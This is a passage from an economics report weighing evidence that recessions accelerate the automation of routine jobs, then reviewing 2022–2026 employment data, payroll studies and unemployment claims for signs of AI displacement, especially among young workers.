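The two studies also measure hiring differently. Goldman divides hires by the number of people employed in the occupation, whereas Cortes and colleagues calculate the share of people looking for work, or outside the labour force, who find a routine job. In the earlier example of photo shops, Goldman's rate stays at 20% while annual hires fall from 2,000 to 800. If 8,000 people want those jobs each year, however, their chance of getting one falls from 25% to 10%, so the same decline would appear as a hiring problem in Cortes and colleagues'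 study but as a separation problem in Goldman's.

Finally, Goldman follows a few badly affected occupations for five years after a disruption, while Cortes and colleagues follow about a third of the adult population for more than three decades. According to Zhao, Goldman found that technology usually causes job losses first and slower hiring later. A short study of the worst-hit occupations would therefore tend to show the effect mainly in separations, and a long study of a broad group mainly in hiring.

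### Industries that always swing with the economy

The economists Foote and Ryan, whose 2014 study Cortes and colleagues discuss, offer a simpler explanation for why middle-skill jobs disappear in recessions. Middle-skill workers are disproportionately employed in manufacturing and construction. These industries shrink in almost every downturn, with or without new technology, because people put off buying cars and houses when they fear for their income.

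Jaimovich and Siu's own figures support this, since they show that routine occupations also bore nearly all the losses in the 1970s, before the long decline in routine work had begun. The concentration of losses in recessions, the most striking feature of Goldman's chart, is therefore poor evidence of automation on its own.

The failure of routine jobs to recover is better evidence, because an industry that merely follows the business cycle should regain its jobs when customers return. Routine occupations did recover after 1975 and 1982, but not after 1990. Manufacturing and construction can't easily explain the fall in clerical jobs either, since hospitals, banks and government offices also employ clerks. Something other than the ordinary cycle must have kept these jobs from coming back, but it could have been foreign competition or weak demand as well as technology.

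Even if technology caused the decline in routine jobs, companies may not have automated faster in recessions. Suppose automation removes 1% of routine jobs every year. During an eight-year expansion, growing demand adds 1% a year, so routine employment stays level. In the two-year recession that follows, falling demand removes 4% a year and automation another 1%. Routine employment falls by about 10%, then stays level through the next expansion.

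| | Effect of demand | Effect of automation | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-year expansion | +8% | −8% | 0% |
| Two-year recession | −8% | −2% | −10% |
| Whole cycle | 0% | −10% | −10% |

Demand has no lasting effect over the whole cycle, and automation causes the entire long-run loss. But on a chart, all the job losses occur in the recession, in the same kind of step as Goldman's. Jaimovich and Siu's 2012 paper has a more detailed model with the same feature. In it, technology advances steadily, but routine jobs disappear mainly in downturns and the recoveries are jobless.

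Briggs makes the stronger claim that companies tend to automate work when the economy starts to slow. Employment figures alone cannot distinguish this from steady automation, because both produce the same stepwise pattern. Testing the claim requires evidence of what individual employers bought, whom they hired and which skills they asked for before and after a recession.

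## Whether recessions led firms to automate routine work

Briggs says companies automate mainly when the economy slows. If so, they must leave useful technology unused for years while business is good, which looks like a waste of money. Economists have offered several explanations for why they would wait, and a few have tested the idea with job adverts, computer purchases and the experience of other countries.

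### Why a company might wait

In 1939, Joseph Schumpeter published a theory that a recession bankrupts the least efficient companies, and more modern ones take over their customers and some of their workers. The theory doesn't require any individual company to change its methods. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016) describes this theory along with newer ones about companies that survive.

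In Robert Hall's version, reorganising an office or factory interrupts work, and less output is lost when there are few orders to fill. Koenders and Rogerson argue that managers focus on growth while sales are rising and on efficiency once sales fall. David Berger argues that layoffs can damage a company's reputation and lose it experienced staff, but that a large enough fall in sales can make them worthwhile.

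Mericle and Mei made a related argument in their October 2025 note for Goldman. According to Lichtenberg, they cited the explanation that "companies use recessions to restructure and streamline their workforce". They gave the example of the recovery from the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing quickly and output rebounded before employment. They expected modest job growth alongside solid output growth to be fairly normal in the coming years, and warned that AI's full effect on jobs might not become clear until a recession. But they doubted that AI would lead to very high unemployment. Their argument is broader than Briggs's because it includes restructuring without automation, such as a retailer closing its worst shops.

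Companies also have less money to spend in a recession, which is a good reason to expect less automation. Investment usually falls in downturns. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) found that companies' use of information technology follows the same cycle, and that this pattern has not weakened since 1985. The paper also cites Caballero and Hammour, who argued that slower adoption of new technology could protect some existing jobs in a recession, but concluded that recessions destroy more jobs overall.

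### A company with ten clerks

Suppose a company has ten clerks, and new software would let six of them do the same work. Each clerk costs $4,000 a month and handles orders that earn the company $10,000. Installing the software takes up half of the clerks' time for two months.

In a boom, all ten clerks are busy. Installation leaves five clerks' work undone for two months, which costs the company $100,000 in lost orders. In a slump, orders fall by 40% and four clerks have nothing to do, so installation leaves only one clerk's work undone and costs $20,000. Waiting for the slump therefore saves $80,000.

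But each month of waiting also costs the company the four clerks' wages that the software would save, or $16,000, so a five-month delay uses up the whole $80,000. A company that expected the boom to last for years would do better to install the software now. Hall's argument can explain a short delay but not one that lasts for most of an expansion, unless the software saves very little. A longer delay needs another explanation, such as managers being too busy to plan the change or layoffs being too expensive.

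If layoffs are costly, the company could also install the software during the boom but keep all ten clerks until sales fall. With the software, it needs six clerks to handle full orders and about four in the slump. The table shows how many clerks it would employ in each case.

| What the company does | Boom | Slump | After orders recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buys the software | 10 | 6 | 10 |
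| Buys it in the boom and cuts jobs at once | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Buys it in the boom but delays the job cuts | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Buys it in the slump | 10 | 4 | 6 |

A company that delays the job cuts until the slump has the same employment record as one that buys the software during the slump. Both cut six jobs in the slump and bring back only two. The slump led the second company to automate, but it only determined when the first company cut the clerks' jobs.

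A recession could bring large job losses within months if companies are already installing AI while keeping staff they no longer need. Companies that have yet to install it would first have to find the money and time to do so during the recession.

### Job adverts before and after the 2008 recession

Hershbein and Kahn studied nearly 100 million online job adverts from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. The analytics company Burning Glass Technologies had gathered them from about 40,000 American job boards and company websites. If the recession pushed companies to adopt new technology, employers in cities with deeper slumps should have started asking for more of the skills needed to work with it.

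The researchers couldn't simply use each city's actual job losses to measure its slump, because a local decision to automate would itself cost jobs. They predicted job growth from each city's mix of industries instead:

predicted job growth in a city = sum of (industry's share of local jobs × industry's national job growth)

Hershbein and Kahn measured the depth of a city's slump by how far this prediction fell between 2006 and 2009. They then compared cities that had deep slumps, such as Detroit, with cities that had mild ones, such as Pittsburgh.

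By 2010, the share of adverts that specified a level of education had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in the cities with deep slumps. The average share in 2007 was 34%. Demand for experience rose by 5 points more, and demand for computer skills and for cognitive skills such as research and problem-solving each rose by about 2 points more. Nearly all of this came from higher requirements within the same occupations rather than a shift towards more skilled ones.

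Employers might simply have become choosier, since a company can ask for a degree the job doesn't need when many people are out of work. If that was the reason, employers should have dropped the requirement once workers were scarce again. Sasser Modestino and two colleagues used a version of the same data and found that requirements fell as local job markets improved.

Hershbein and Kahn reply that this conclusion relies heavily on a temporary dip in 2012. In their results, unemployment in the two groups of cities had converged by 2015, but 85% of the extra demand for experience and about three-quarters of the extra demand for education remained. The same companies were largely responsible, since 60–70% of the average company's increase between 2007 and 2010 lasted until 2015. The results changed little when they accounted for local unemployment by education level.

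Later data also show a lasting increase. *Structural Increases in Skill Demand After the Great Recession* reports that the share of vacancies requiring a bachelor's degree rose by more than 60% between 2007 and 2019, while workers were becoming harder to find. This makes it unlikely that employers were only taking advantage of high unemployment. But it suggests that they kept raising their requirements during a long expansion, without a recession to prompt them.

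The gap between cities is small compared with the national change. Across the country, the share of adverts with an education requirement rose by 23 percentage points between 2007 and 2010–15. Hershbein and Kahn excluded this national rise from their estimates because other things could have caused it, such as a change in which companies advertised online. Their evidence shows that a deeper slump had a lasting effect on hiring, but it doesn't show that the recession caused most of the national increase.

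Nearly half of the effect came from changes within companies. Almost as much came from turnover among companies, because those that began advertising jobs after the recession asked for more skills than those that had stopped. This fits Schumpeter's theory, although a company that stopped advertising may only have frozen hiring rather than closed.

### What companies bought

To check whether technology was behind the new requirements, Hershbein and Kahn used surveys of the number of personal computers at American workplaces. Between 2006 and 2012, workplaces in cities with deep slumps added 1.5 more computers per employee than workplaces elsewhere. The calculation uses the number of employees before the recession, so job cuts do not inflate the result. The estimate is smaller without a few extreme values.

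Companies in the two groups of cities had been buying computers at similar rates before the recession. The gap that later opened between them had narrowed by 2014 and was no longer statistically significant. If companies in the other cities were catching up, the recession changed when companies bought computers more than whether they bought them.

Investment and skill requirements were also linked at individual companies. In cities with deep slumps, skill requirements rose 30–50% more at companies that had added many computers than at those that had added few. The researchers found a similar link for investment in property, plant and equipment at publicly traded companies. These results are consistent with the general fall in investment during recessions because they compare cities and companies with one another.

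This is the best evidence that some companies invested because of the recession. But a count of personal computers does not show what people used them for, and a company could buy them for newly hired analysts without replacing any clerks. Hershbein and Kahn also use "routine-biased technological change" to cover both machines and cheap overseas labour, so a bank that moved its call centre abroad and hired graduates to manage the contract would fit most of their results without automating anything.

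### Clerks kept their share of jobs

The effects on the two kinds of routine work were very different. The table compares cities that had deep slumps with cities that had mild ones.

| | Routine manual jobs | Routine cognitive jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Much larger rise than in other jobs | Slightly larger rise than in other jobs |
| Share of local employment | Fell by about 2 percentage points more, then regained half | Rose slightly |
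| Skill requirements | No lasting extra rise | Lasting extra rise |
| Pay | Little difference | About 0.5% higher by 2015 |

In 2009, a deep slump raised the layoff rate by about 2.3 percentage points among routine manual workers and by 0.8 points among other workers. Automation or weak demand could have caused this, but the partial recovery by 2015 suggests weak demand caused some of the loss.

Clerical and sales jobs held their share of local employment where the slump was worst, and employers asked more of the people who did them. These results do not fit the idea that employers used the recession to replace clerks with software. Hershbein and Kahn give the example of a salesperson who once spent most of the day talking to clients and now also has to analyse data about them, which makes the job less routine but does not eliminate it.

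Yet routine cognitive jobs per person fell 13% nationally between 2007 and 2012, according to Cortes and colleagues. Both results can be correct, because comparing cities hides any change that happens everywhere. If software removed one clerical job in ten in both Detroit and Pittsburgh, the comparison would show no effect. The two teams also sort jobs differently. Hershbein and Kahn's ranking of routine cognitive jobs correlates at only 0.21 with the classification Jaimovich and Siu used, compared with 0.66 for routine manual jobs.

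The decline in clerical work therefore looks more like a national trend than a response to local slumps. The recession could still have contributed, because a national bank that loses money on mortgages in Detroit may also cut clerks in Pittsburgh.

### Recoveries in other countries

Other rich countries use much the same technology as the United States, and their middle-skill jobs have also declined. If technology alone caused jobless recoveries, those countries should have had them too. Graetz and Michaels tested this with data on 71 recessions in 17 countries, including the United States, between 1970 and 2011. They measured hours worked in 28 industries and compared recoveries before and after 1985:

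change in recoveries = (growth in recoveries − growth in normal years, since 1986) − (growth in recoveries − growth in normal years, before 1986)

They then checked whether this change was worse in industries with more routine work, such as finance, retail and parts of manufacturing. The table shows the extra change in annual growth in hours for an industry one standard deviation more routine than average.

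| | All 17 countries | United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| First year after a recession | −0.3 percentage points | −2.0 percentage points |
| Second year after a recession | +0.2 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |

Only the American result for the first year is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for all 17 countries is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the American one. Across these countries, employment did not recover significantly more slowly after 1985, even though output did. Industries that were more exposed to industrial robots did no worse than before. The only partial exception was industries that relied heavily on information technology, where hours grew somewhat more slowly in the first year of recovery but not in the second.

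Graetz and Michaels also compared countries by how many jobs their routine-heavy industries had lost over the long run. Countries with larger losses did not have weaker recoveries in those industries, although they should have if technology were the main cause of weak recoveries.

Industry data can miss some automation. When a school replaces its clerks with software, the lost jobs are counted under education, one of the least routine industries. But the American data have the same limitation and still show an effect, so this limitation can't easily explain the difference between countries.

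Something about the United States must matter as well. American companies may use technology differently, and Graetz and Michaels cite research showing that American multinationals in Europe get more out of information technology than other companies there. They also mention longer unemployment benefits, which may slow hiring, and the decline of unions. Weaker unions could make it easier for companies to choose which workers to dismiss in a slump and not rehire them. In the example of the ten clerks, the company could then use the slump to cut jobs that software had already made unnecessary.

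Goldman's forecast also covers other developed economies. If its evidence about recessions comes mainly from the United States, AI's effects elsewhere may depend less on the business cycle.

### Competition from China

Factories also faced a sharp increase in foreign competition after the 2001 recession. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of American manufacturing imports rose from 10.9% that year to 23.1% in 2011. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, estimated how many American jobs Chinese competition eliminated.

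They compared 392 manufacturing industries to see whether those with the fastest growth in Chinese imports lost the most jobs. American demand can affect both imports and jobs, so they used only the part of China's export growth that was common to several high-income countries. They then extended the estimate to other industries and local economies.

| Effects included in the estimate | US jobs lost, 1999–2011 |
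|---|---|
| Manufacturers competing directly with Chinese imports | 560,000 |
| The same, plus links between manufacturers and their suppliers and customers | 985,000 |
| The same links across the whole economy | 1.98 million |
| Local effects, including lower spending by people who lost income | 2.4 million |

Manufacturing employment fell from 17.2 million to 11.4 million over the same period. Chinese imports directly account for about 10% of that fall, or about 17% counting the links between industries. Comparing only similar industries, such as two kinds of clothing manufacturer, lowers the direct estimate to roughly 300,000 jobs, but the researchers think this probably understates the effect.

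Trade can help explain why factories did not rehire after 2001, because Chinese imports kept growing throughout the recovery. It is a poor explanation for the first jobless recovery, which followed the 1990–91 recession. China supplied only 4.5% of manufacturing imports in 1991, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that Chinese imports had much weaker effects on jobs in the 1990s than in the 2000s.

Some of the jobs lost to trade were in offices. A given rise in imports reduced employment of non-production staff at manufacturing companies, including clerks and managers, by about four-fifths as much as it reduced employment of production workers. Companies outside manufacturing that supplied manufacturers also lost jobs. But Chinese imports cannot explain why hospitals and town halls need fewer typists.

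Economists also cannot subtract trade's share and attribute the remainder to automation, because weak demand and other foreign competition account for part of the remainder. Hershbein and Kahn note that trade can also encourage automation, citing a study of European companies that adopted more technology when they faced Chinese competition. A worker who loses a job to a machine that the company bought to compete with China has lost it to both trade and automation.

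### How the housing boom hid factory losses

Manufacturing lost jobs steadily through the 2000s, but overall employment figures did not show the full effect until the housing market collapsed. Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo (2016), in *The Masking of the Decline in Manufacturing Employment by the Housing Bubble*, argue that construction jobs made up for the loss until then.

Construction employment rose by about three million between the mid-1990s and 2006, when it peaked at nearly eight million. Between 2000 and 2006, the new construction jobs largely offset the losses in manufacturing. By 2010, construction employment had fallen back to its 1996 level and manufacturing had continued to shrink. The share of men aged 25–54 without a four-year degree who worked in either sector fell from about 30% in 2008 to 23% in 2014.

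To test whether the housing boom hid factory job losses, Charles and colleagues compared 275 urban areas. They measured both in each area between 2000 and 2006, then followed the employment rate of men without a four-year degree.

| Effect on the men's employment rate | By 2006 | By 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory losses one standard deviation larger | −0.9 percentage points | −1.2 percentage points |
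| Housing boom one standard deviation larger | +1.3 percentage points | Close to zero |

The effect of the factory losses lasted after that of the housing boom had disappeared. The researchers also examined surveys of 2,161 men who had lost manufacturing jobs. During the boom, those in areas where housing boomed most were about 9 percentage points more likely to have found new work, compared with an average re-employment rate of 69%. About half the difference came from construction jobs.

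This could explain much of the sudden drop in routine manual jobs after 2007, because the category includes both construction and factory jobs. As machine operators became builders between 2000 and 2006, the total stayed fairly level. When the building work ended, several years of factory losses seemed to happen at once. If Goldman also counts construction workers as routine, part of the 2008 step on its chart has the same cause.

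The pace of job loss changed less in manufacturing alone. The sector lost about 3.2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007, then 2.5 million between 2007 and 2011, or roughly 3% a year before the recession and 5% a year during and after it. The recession sped up the decline, but more than half of the losses came before it.

A later article, *Housing Booms, Manufacturing Decline, and Labor Market Outcomes* (Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo, 2019), attributes about 40% of the fall in US employment during the 2000s to the decline of manufacturing. This figure includes factory jobs lost to machines as well as to imports, so it mainly weakens the argument about timing and is not evidence against technology as a cause.

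The housing boom and bust explain less of the decline in clerical work. Among women without a four-year degree, almost all the jobs added during the boom were in services and related industries, including finance, insurance and property. Some mortgage clerks probably lost their jobs in the bust, but a housing collapse can't explain a lasting decline in clerical work in other industries.

### How much of the losses technology explains

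The evidence shows where technology most likely caused the loss of routine jobs around 2001 and 2008, but it does not support a single percentage for technology's share of those losses.

| Cause | Routine manual jobs | Routine cognitive jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports | Some factory losses, mainly after 2001 | Some office jobs at manufacturers and their suppliers |
| Housing boom and bust | Construction losses after 2006, and the delay before earlier factory losses showed | Some jobs in property and finance |
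| Technology | Probably a substantial part of the long-run factory decline | The most likely main cause of the long-run decline, along with work sent abroad |

There is little direct evidence that the 2001 recession led companies to automate. The job adverts that Hershbein and Kahn studied begin in 2007, and the job losses from the 2001 recession centred on manufacturing, where Chinese competition was growing quickly. Technology probably still helped to prevent some factory and office jobs from returning.

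The evidence that a recession led firms to automate routine work is better for 2008. Companies in the worst-affected cities bought more computers and permanently raised their skill requirements. But the collapse of construction accounts for part of the loss of manual jobs, and the loss of clerical jobs was not concentrated where the slump was deepest.

The evidence for Briggs's view is therefore good on when workers lose their jobs but weaker on when companies automate. The United States has not had a recession since generative AI became widespread, so neither claim has been tested directly with this technology. Employment in the American information sector, which includes software, telecoms and data processing, still fell by 10% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while output rose by 35%, according to Human Resources Director. If AI caused much of that fall, some companies are automating without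 waiting for a recession, although some of these employers had also hired too many people during the pandemic.

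## Employment data and worker surveys since the arrival of generative AI

There has been no recession since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so employment data can test only one half of Briggs's account, that automation eliminates few jobs while the economy is healthy. The data can also show whether the first losses are falling on routine jobs, as job losses did in 2001 and 2008.

### Few layoffs and few hires

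American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also revised its figures for September and October down by 78,000 jobs. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Over the past year, the labour force has shrunk by a million people.

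The jobs report is weak evidence that AI is displacing workers. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, but most jobs in those industries involve physical work that language models can't do. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one.

Layoffs are rare. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of employees, and hired 5.4 million, or 3.4%. Lichtenberg reports that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest in the history of the series. Goldman's economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire form of full employment". With or without AI, such a market is difficult for people looking for their first job, though comfortable for those who already have one.

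### Goldman's estimates of the effect so far

In April, Peng estimated that AI was reducing employment by a net 16,000 jobs a month. Goldman Sachs puts the gain from augmentation at about 9,000 jobs a month, which implies that substitution was eliminating about 25,000. The net effect had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points over the previous year. Peng thought the true effect on total employment was probably smaller, because the estimate doesn't fully account for construction workers hired to build data centres or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes.

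Goldman has since published several other figures. The December figures come from its AI Adoption Tracker, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| April | 16,000 fewer jobs a month | Net effect on payroll growth over the previous year |
| June | 11,000 fewer jobs a month | Net effect in the industries that AI affects |
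| October | About 10,000 jobs below trend over three months | Employment in the most exposed industries |
| December | 208,000 layoffs | Cuts announced from May 2023 to October 2026 in which the company named AI as the reason |
| December | 319,000 jobs above trend | Construction work linked to data centres, since 2022 |
| December | 25.0% of establishments | Workplaces that use AI in any business function |

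Adding these figures together or subtracting one from another would be misleading. Suppose a bank lays off 100 call-centre workers, citing AI, and leaves another 100 posts empty as people quit. The count of AI layoffs rises by 100 and employment in the industry falls 200 below trend, so adding the two would count the laid-off workers twice. If 150 of the people who would have held those jobs find work elsewhere, national employment is down by only 50. A builder may also hire 100 electricians for a data centre, but those jobs end when the building is finished, and few call-centre workers could do them. Subtracting 208,000 layoffs from 319,000 construction jobs therefore does not give AI's net effect on employment.

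All the estimates of job losses are small. The 208,000 layoffs average about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of the 1.6 million people employers laid off in September. Briggs's forecast of 15 million displaced workers over ten years averages 125,000 a month, five times the 25,000 that Peng's figures imply for substitution. If the forecast is right, most of the displacement is still to come.

The count of AI layoffs also depends on what companies choose to announce. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts that employers blamed on AI in May, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's ability to replace people cannot explain a thirtyfold drop in five months. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Andy Challenger of the outplacement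 firm suggested that one reason for the mismatch is that companies are moving the money for these roles to AI, whether or not AI takes over the work. A company that dismisses 500 people to help pay for data centres can truthfully name AI as the reason, even if no software does their work.

A Census Bureau survey found that 25.0% of establishments use AI and another 28.2% expect to within six months. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it, while growth in use has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. Goldman has found that, outside manufacturing, industries that use AI more have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. The link is statistically significant, but technology companies adopted AI early and also hired too many people during the pandemic, so they would show the same pattern even if AI had replaced nobody.

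### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economy-wide figures could hide a large effect on a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such an effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022.

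Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22–25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in 2022, the exposed occupations had 89 by June 2026 and the others had 110:

shortfall = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 19%

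The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Separation rates have fallen since 2022 in almost every group, and they fell at least as much for young people in highly exposed jobs as for those in the least exposed jobs. Hiring rates also fell, and they fell further for young people in exposed jobs.

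Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated substitution from augmentation, using data on how people use Claude. Employment growth among workers aged 22–25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose AI use leaned one standard deviation more towards automation. AI use that complements workers had no such link with young people's employment, and was associated with growth about 2 points higher among workers aged 41–49. This gives some support to Peng's view that exposure alone is a poor guide to who loses out.

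The table compares workers aged 22–25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The size of the gap between the two groups is much less certain than its direction.

| Data and adjustments | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| ADP, November 2022 to June 2026, no adjustment | −18 points |
| Adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Adjusted for remote work | −15 points |
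| Adjusted for share of graduates | −9 points |
| Adjusted for all three | −8 points (not statistically significant) |
| ADP, 2022 to 2024 only | −13 points |
| American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 points (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate. The smaller figure is nearer the truth if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But generative AI is good at the sort of knowledge people learn at university, so it may be hurting graduates in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The last two rows are more worrying, because a large government survey shows a gap about a sixth as big as the one in ADP's records over the same years. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer and have more jobs exposed to AI.

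Timing is another difficulty. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the risk of unemployment in these jobs was already rising in early 2022, when hardly anyone was using generative AI at work. In the ADP data, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30, the first 13 of which only reversed the pandemic boom. In their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the reversal was complete by November 2022 and the gap kept widening for more than three years afterwards, long after interest rates had peaked. They still describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause.

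### Losses in routine and non-routine work

The early losses are split between routine and non-routine desk work. In August, Goldman's economists compared employment in exposed industries with its earlier trend. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026) reports that employment in American call centres was 39% below trend, the largest shortfall it mentions. Call centre employment was 33% below trend in Canada and 27% below in Germany. Employment in software publishing, advertising and management consulting was also well below trend.

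| Kind of work | Jobs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Customer service | Call centres far below trend in three countries |
| Routine cognitive | Clerks, tellers, receptionists | Slower growth in young people's employment than in less exposed jobs |
| Non-routine cognitive | Software | Software publishing below trend, and young tech workers' unemployment above the rate for all tech workers |
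| Non-routine cognitive | Marketing, graphic design, consulting | Advertising and consulting below trend, and Goldman sees AI holding back jobs in marketing and design |
| Routine manual | Factory work | Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs in November |

The 39% shortfall is measured against the trend, so it differs from the actual fall in employment. If a country had 100,000 call-centre workers and the trend pointed to 110,000, a 39% shortfall would leave about 67,000, a fall of a third. Moving call centres abroad would also reduce employment in rich countries, so AI may not account for all of the shortfall.

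The evidence on office administration is less direct. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among jobs that people can rarely do from home, young people's employment also grew more slowly where exposure was higher. The exposed jobs in this group include file clerks, bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers and receptionists. They also found that in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and shrank in the most exposed, a gap that extended to workers up to the age of 30. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, young people's employment fell with little difference between more and less exposed jobs.

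Exposed occupations with few graduates are probably mostly routine office and customer service jobs. If so, the link between AI exposure and lost jobs is clearer in routine desk work than in the professions, despite the attention programmers have received. The weak market for young graduates looks more general and may have causes besides AI.

The study also distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment has grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. These categories overlap with "routine" and "non-routine" but aren't the same. A junior lawyer's knowledge of case law is codified, but nobody could write out explicit rules for arguing a case, so the work is non-routine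 by the 2003 definition. The distinction could explain why AI affects jobs that earlier software did not. However, the result for codified knowledge is no longer significant after adjusting for education, so it is only weak evidence.

Factory workers lost the most jobs in past recessions but have so far gained from AI. Makers of fabricated metals, computers and electronics added 6,500 jobs in November, partly to supply data centres, and specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800. For now, only routine desk jobs are following the pattern in Goldman's historical chart.

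### Why hiring has fallen before separations rise

In the 25 occupations in Goldman's October note, technology usually raised separations first and slowed hiring later. But the current weak hiring of young people is closer to what Cortes and colleagues found for the long decline of routine work, in which fewer people, especially young people, entered routine jobs.

The scale of the decline is part of the explanation. An employer with staff turnover of 20% a year can shrink by 5% a year without dismissing anyone if it replaces three of every four workers who leave. To shrink by 17% a year, as photo processors did, it could replace only three of every 20, and most employers would start laying people off before that. Employment in the most exposed jobs is still growing slightly, so few employers have reached that point.

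Many of Goldman's 25 occupations probably also went through a recession within five years of being disrupted, and layoffs rise in recessions. If Briggs is right, separations in AI-exposed jobs should jump in the next recession. Until then, his advice to watch layoffs for early signs of displacement could be misleading, since almost none of the gap in the ADP data would have shown up in layoff figures.

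In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched unemployment benefit claims to the AI exposure scores of claimants' last jobs. They found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations up to May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25 and 27.8% in 2017–19, a difference that is not statistically significant. But after ChatGPT's release, claims rose and stayed high among exposed workers with degrees, those in the San Francisco Bay Area, and those in technology and professional services.

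As a check, the researchers looked at large layoffs that companies had plausibly made because of AI. Unemployment claims from exposed workers jumped after each announcement, so the method can detect AI layoffs when they are large enough. The newest figures show no sign of widespread AI layoffs. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) puts claims from highly exposed occupations at about 49,800 in October, down 1.3% from September.

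The California data are incomplete where the ADP data show the most change. People who have never had a job, or have not worked for long enough, can't claim unemployment benefit, so a graduate looking for a first job doesn't appear in the data. The rise in claims from graduates in technology must therefore come from people who had jobs and lost them. The cause could be AI, or technology companies dismissing people they had hired during the remote-work boom.

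### Studies that find no effect on jobs, or an effect on pay

Several researchers have looked for job losses from AI and not found them. Before the latest ADP results, Chandar found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms that adopted AI did not significantly change their employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts two American studies. Johnston and Makridis link AI to rising employment in exposed sectors, while Tucker finds that exposed industries hired fewer people at the start of their careers. Both could be right, since an industry can grow while hiring fewer beginners.

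*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses industry payrolls up to early 2026 and finds that job losses in established work were 1.1 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure to large language models, with a standard error of 1.9. The true figure could plausibly lie between about −3 and +5 points, which rules out a collapse in exposed industries but not a moderate effect. According to the paper, no effect and a slow effect would look the same in industry payrolls so far. If AI is having a slow effect, it should appear first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed occupations, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it.

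Employers could also respond by holding down pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment company Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025:

effect of AI = change in exposed occupations after 2023 − change in other occupations after 2023

Edlich and Slok found no effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations where people use Claude heavily. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners had no significant change. They estimate that the lower wage growth costs 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

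The method works only if pay in the two groups would have moved together without AI. Anything else that slowed pay for low-paid workers in exposed occupations after 2023 would look like an effect of AI. The effect is also strongest among service workers, which is odd because people mostly use AI at desks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs in the ADP data. Among people who stayed with the same employer, those in exposed jobs got slightly smaller pay rises, a difference in the same direction as Edlich and Slok's result but far smaller. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so the ADP data could miss some cuts in well-paid jobs, though not many in low-paid ones. The evidence that AI has affected young people's hiring is better than the evidence that it has affected wages.

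### What has happened to displaced workers

In late October, Goldman published its first evidence on people who had already lost AI-exposed jobs. Mei used a government survey that asks Americans every two years whether they lost a job in the previous three years and what happened next. The sample has more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025.

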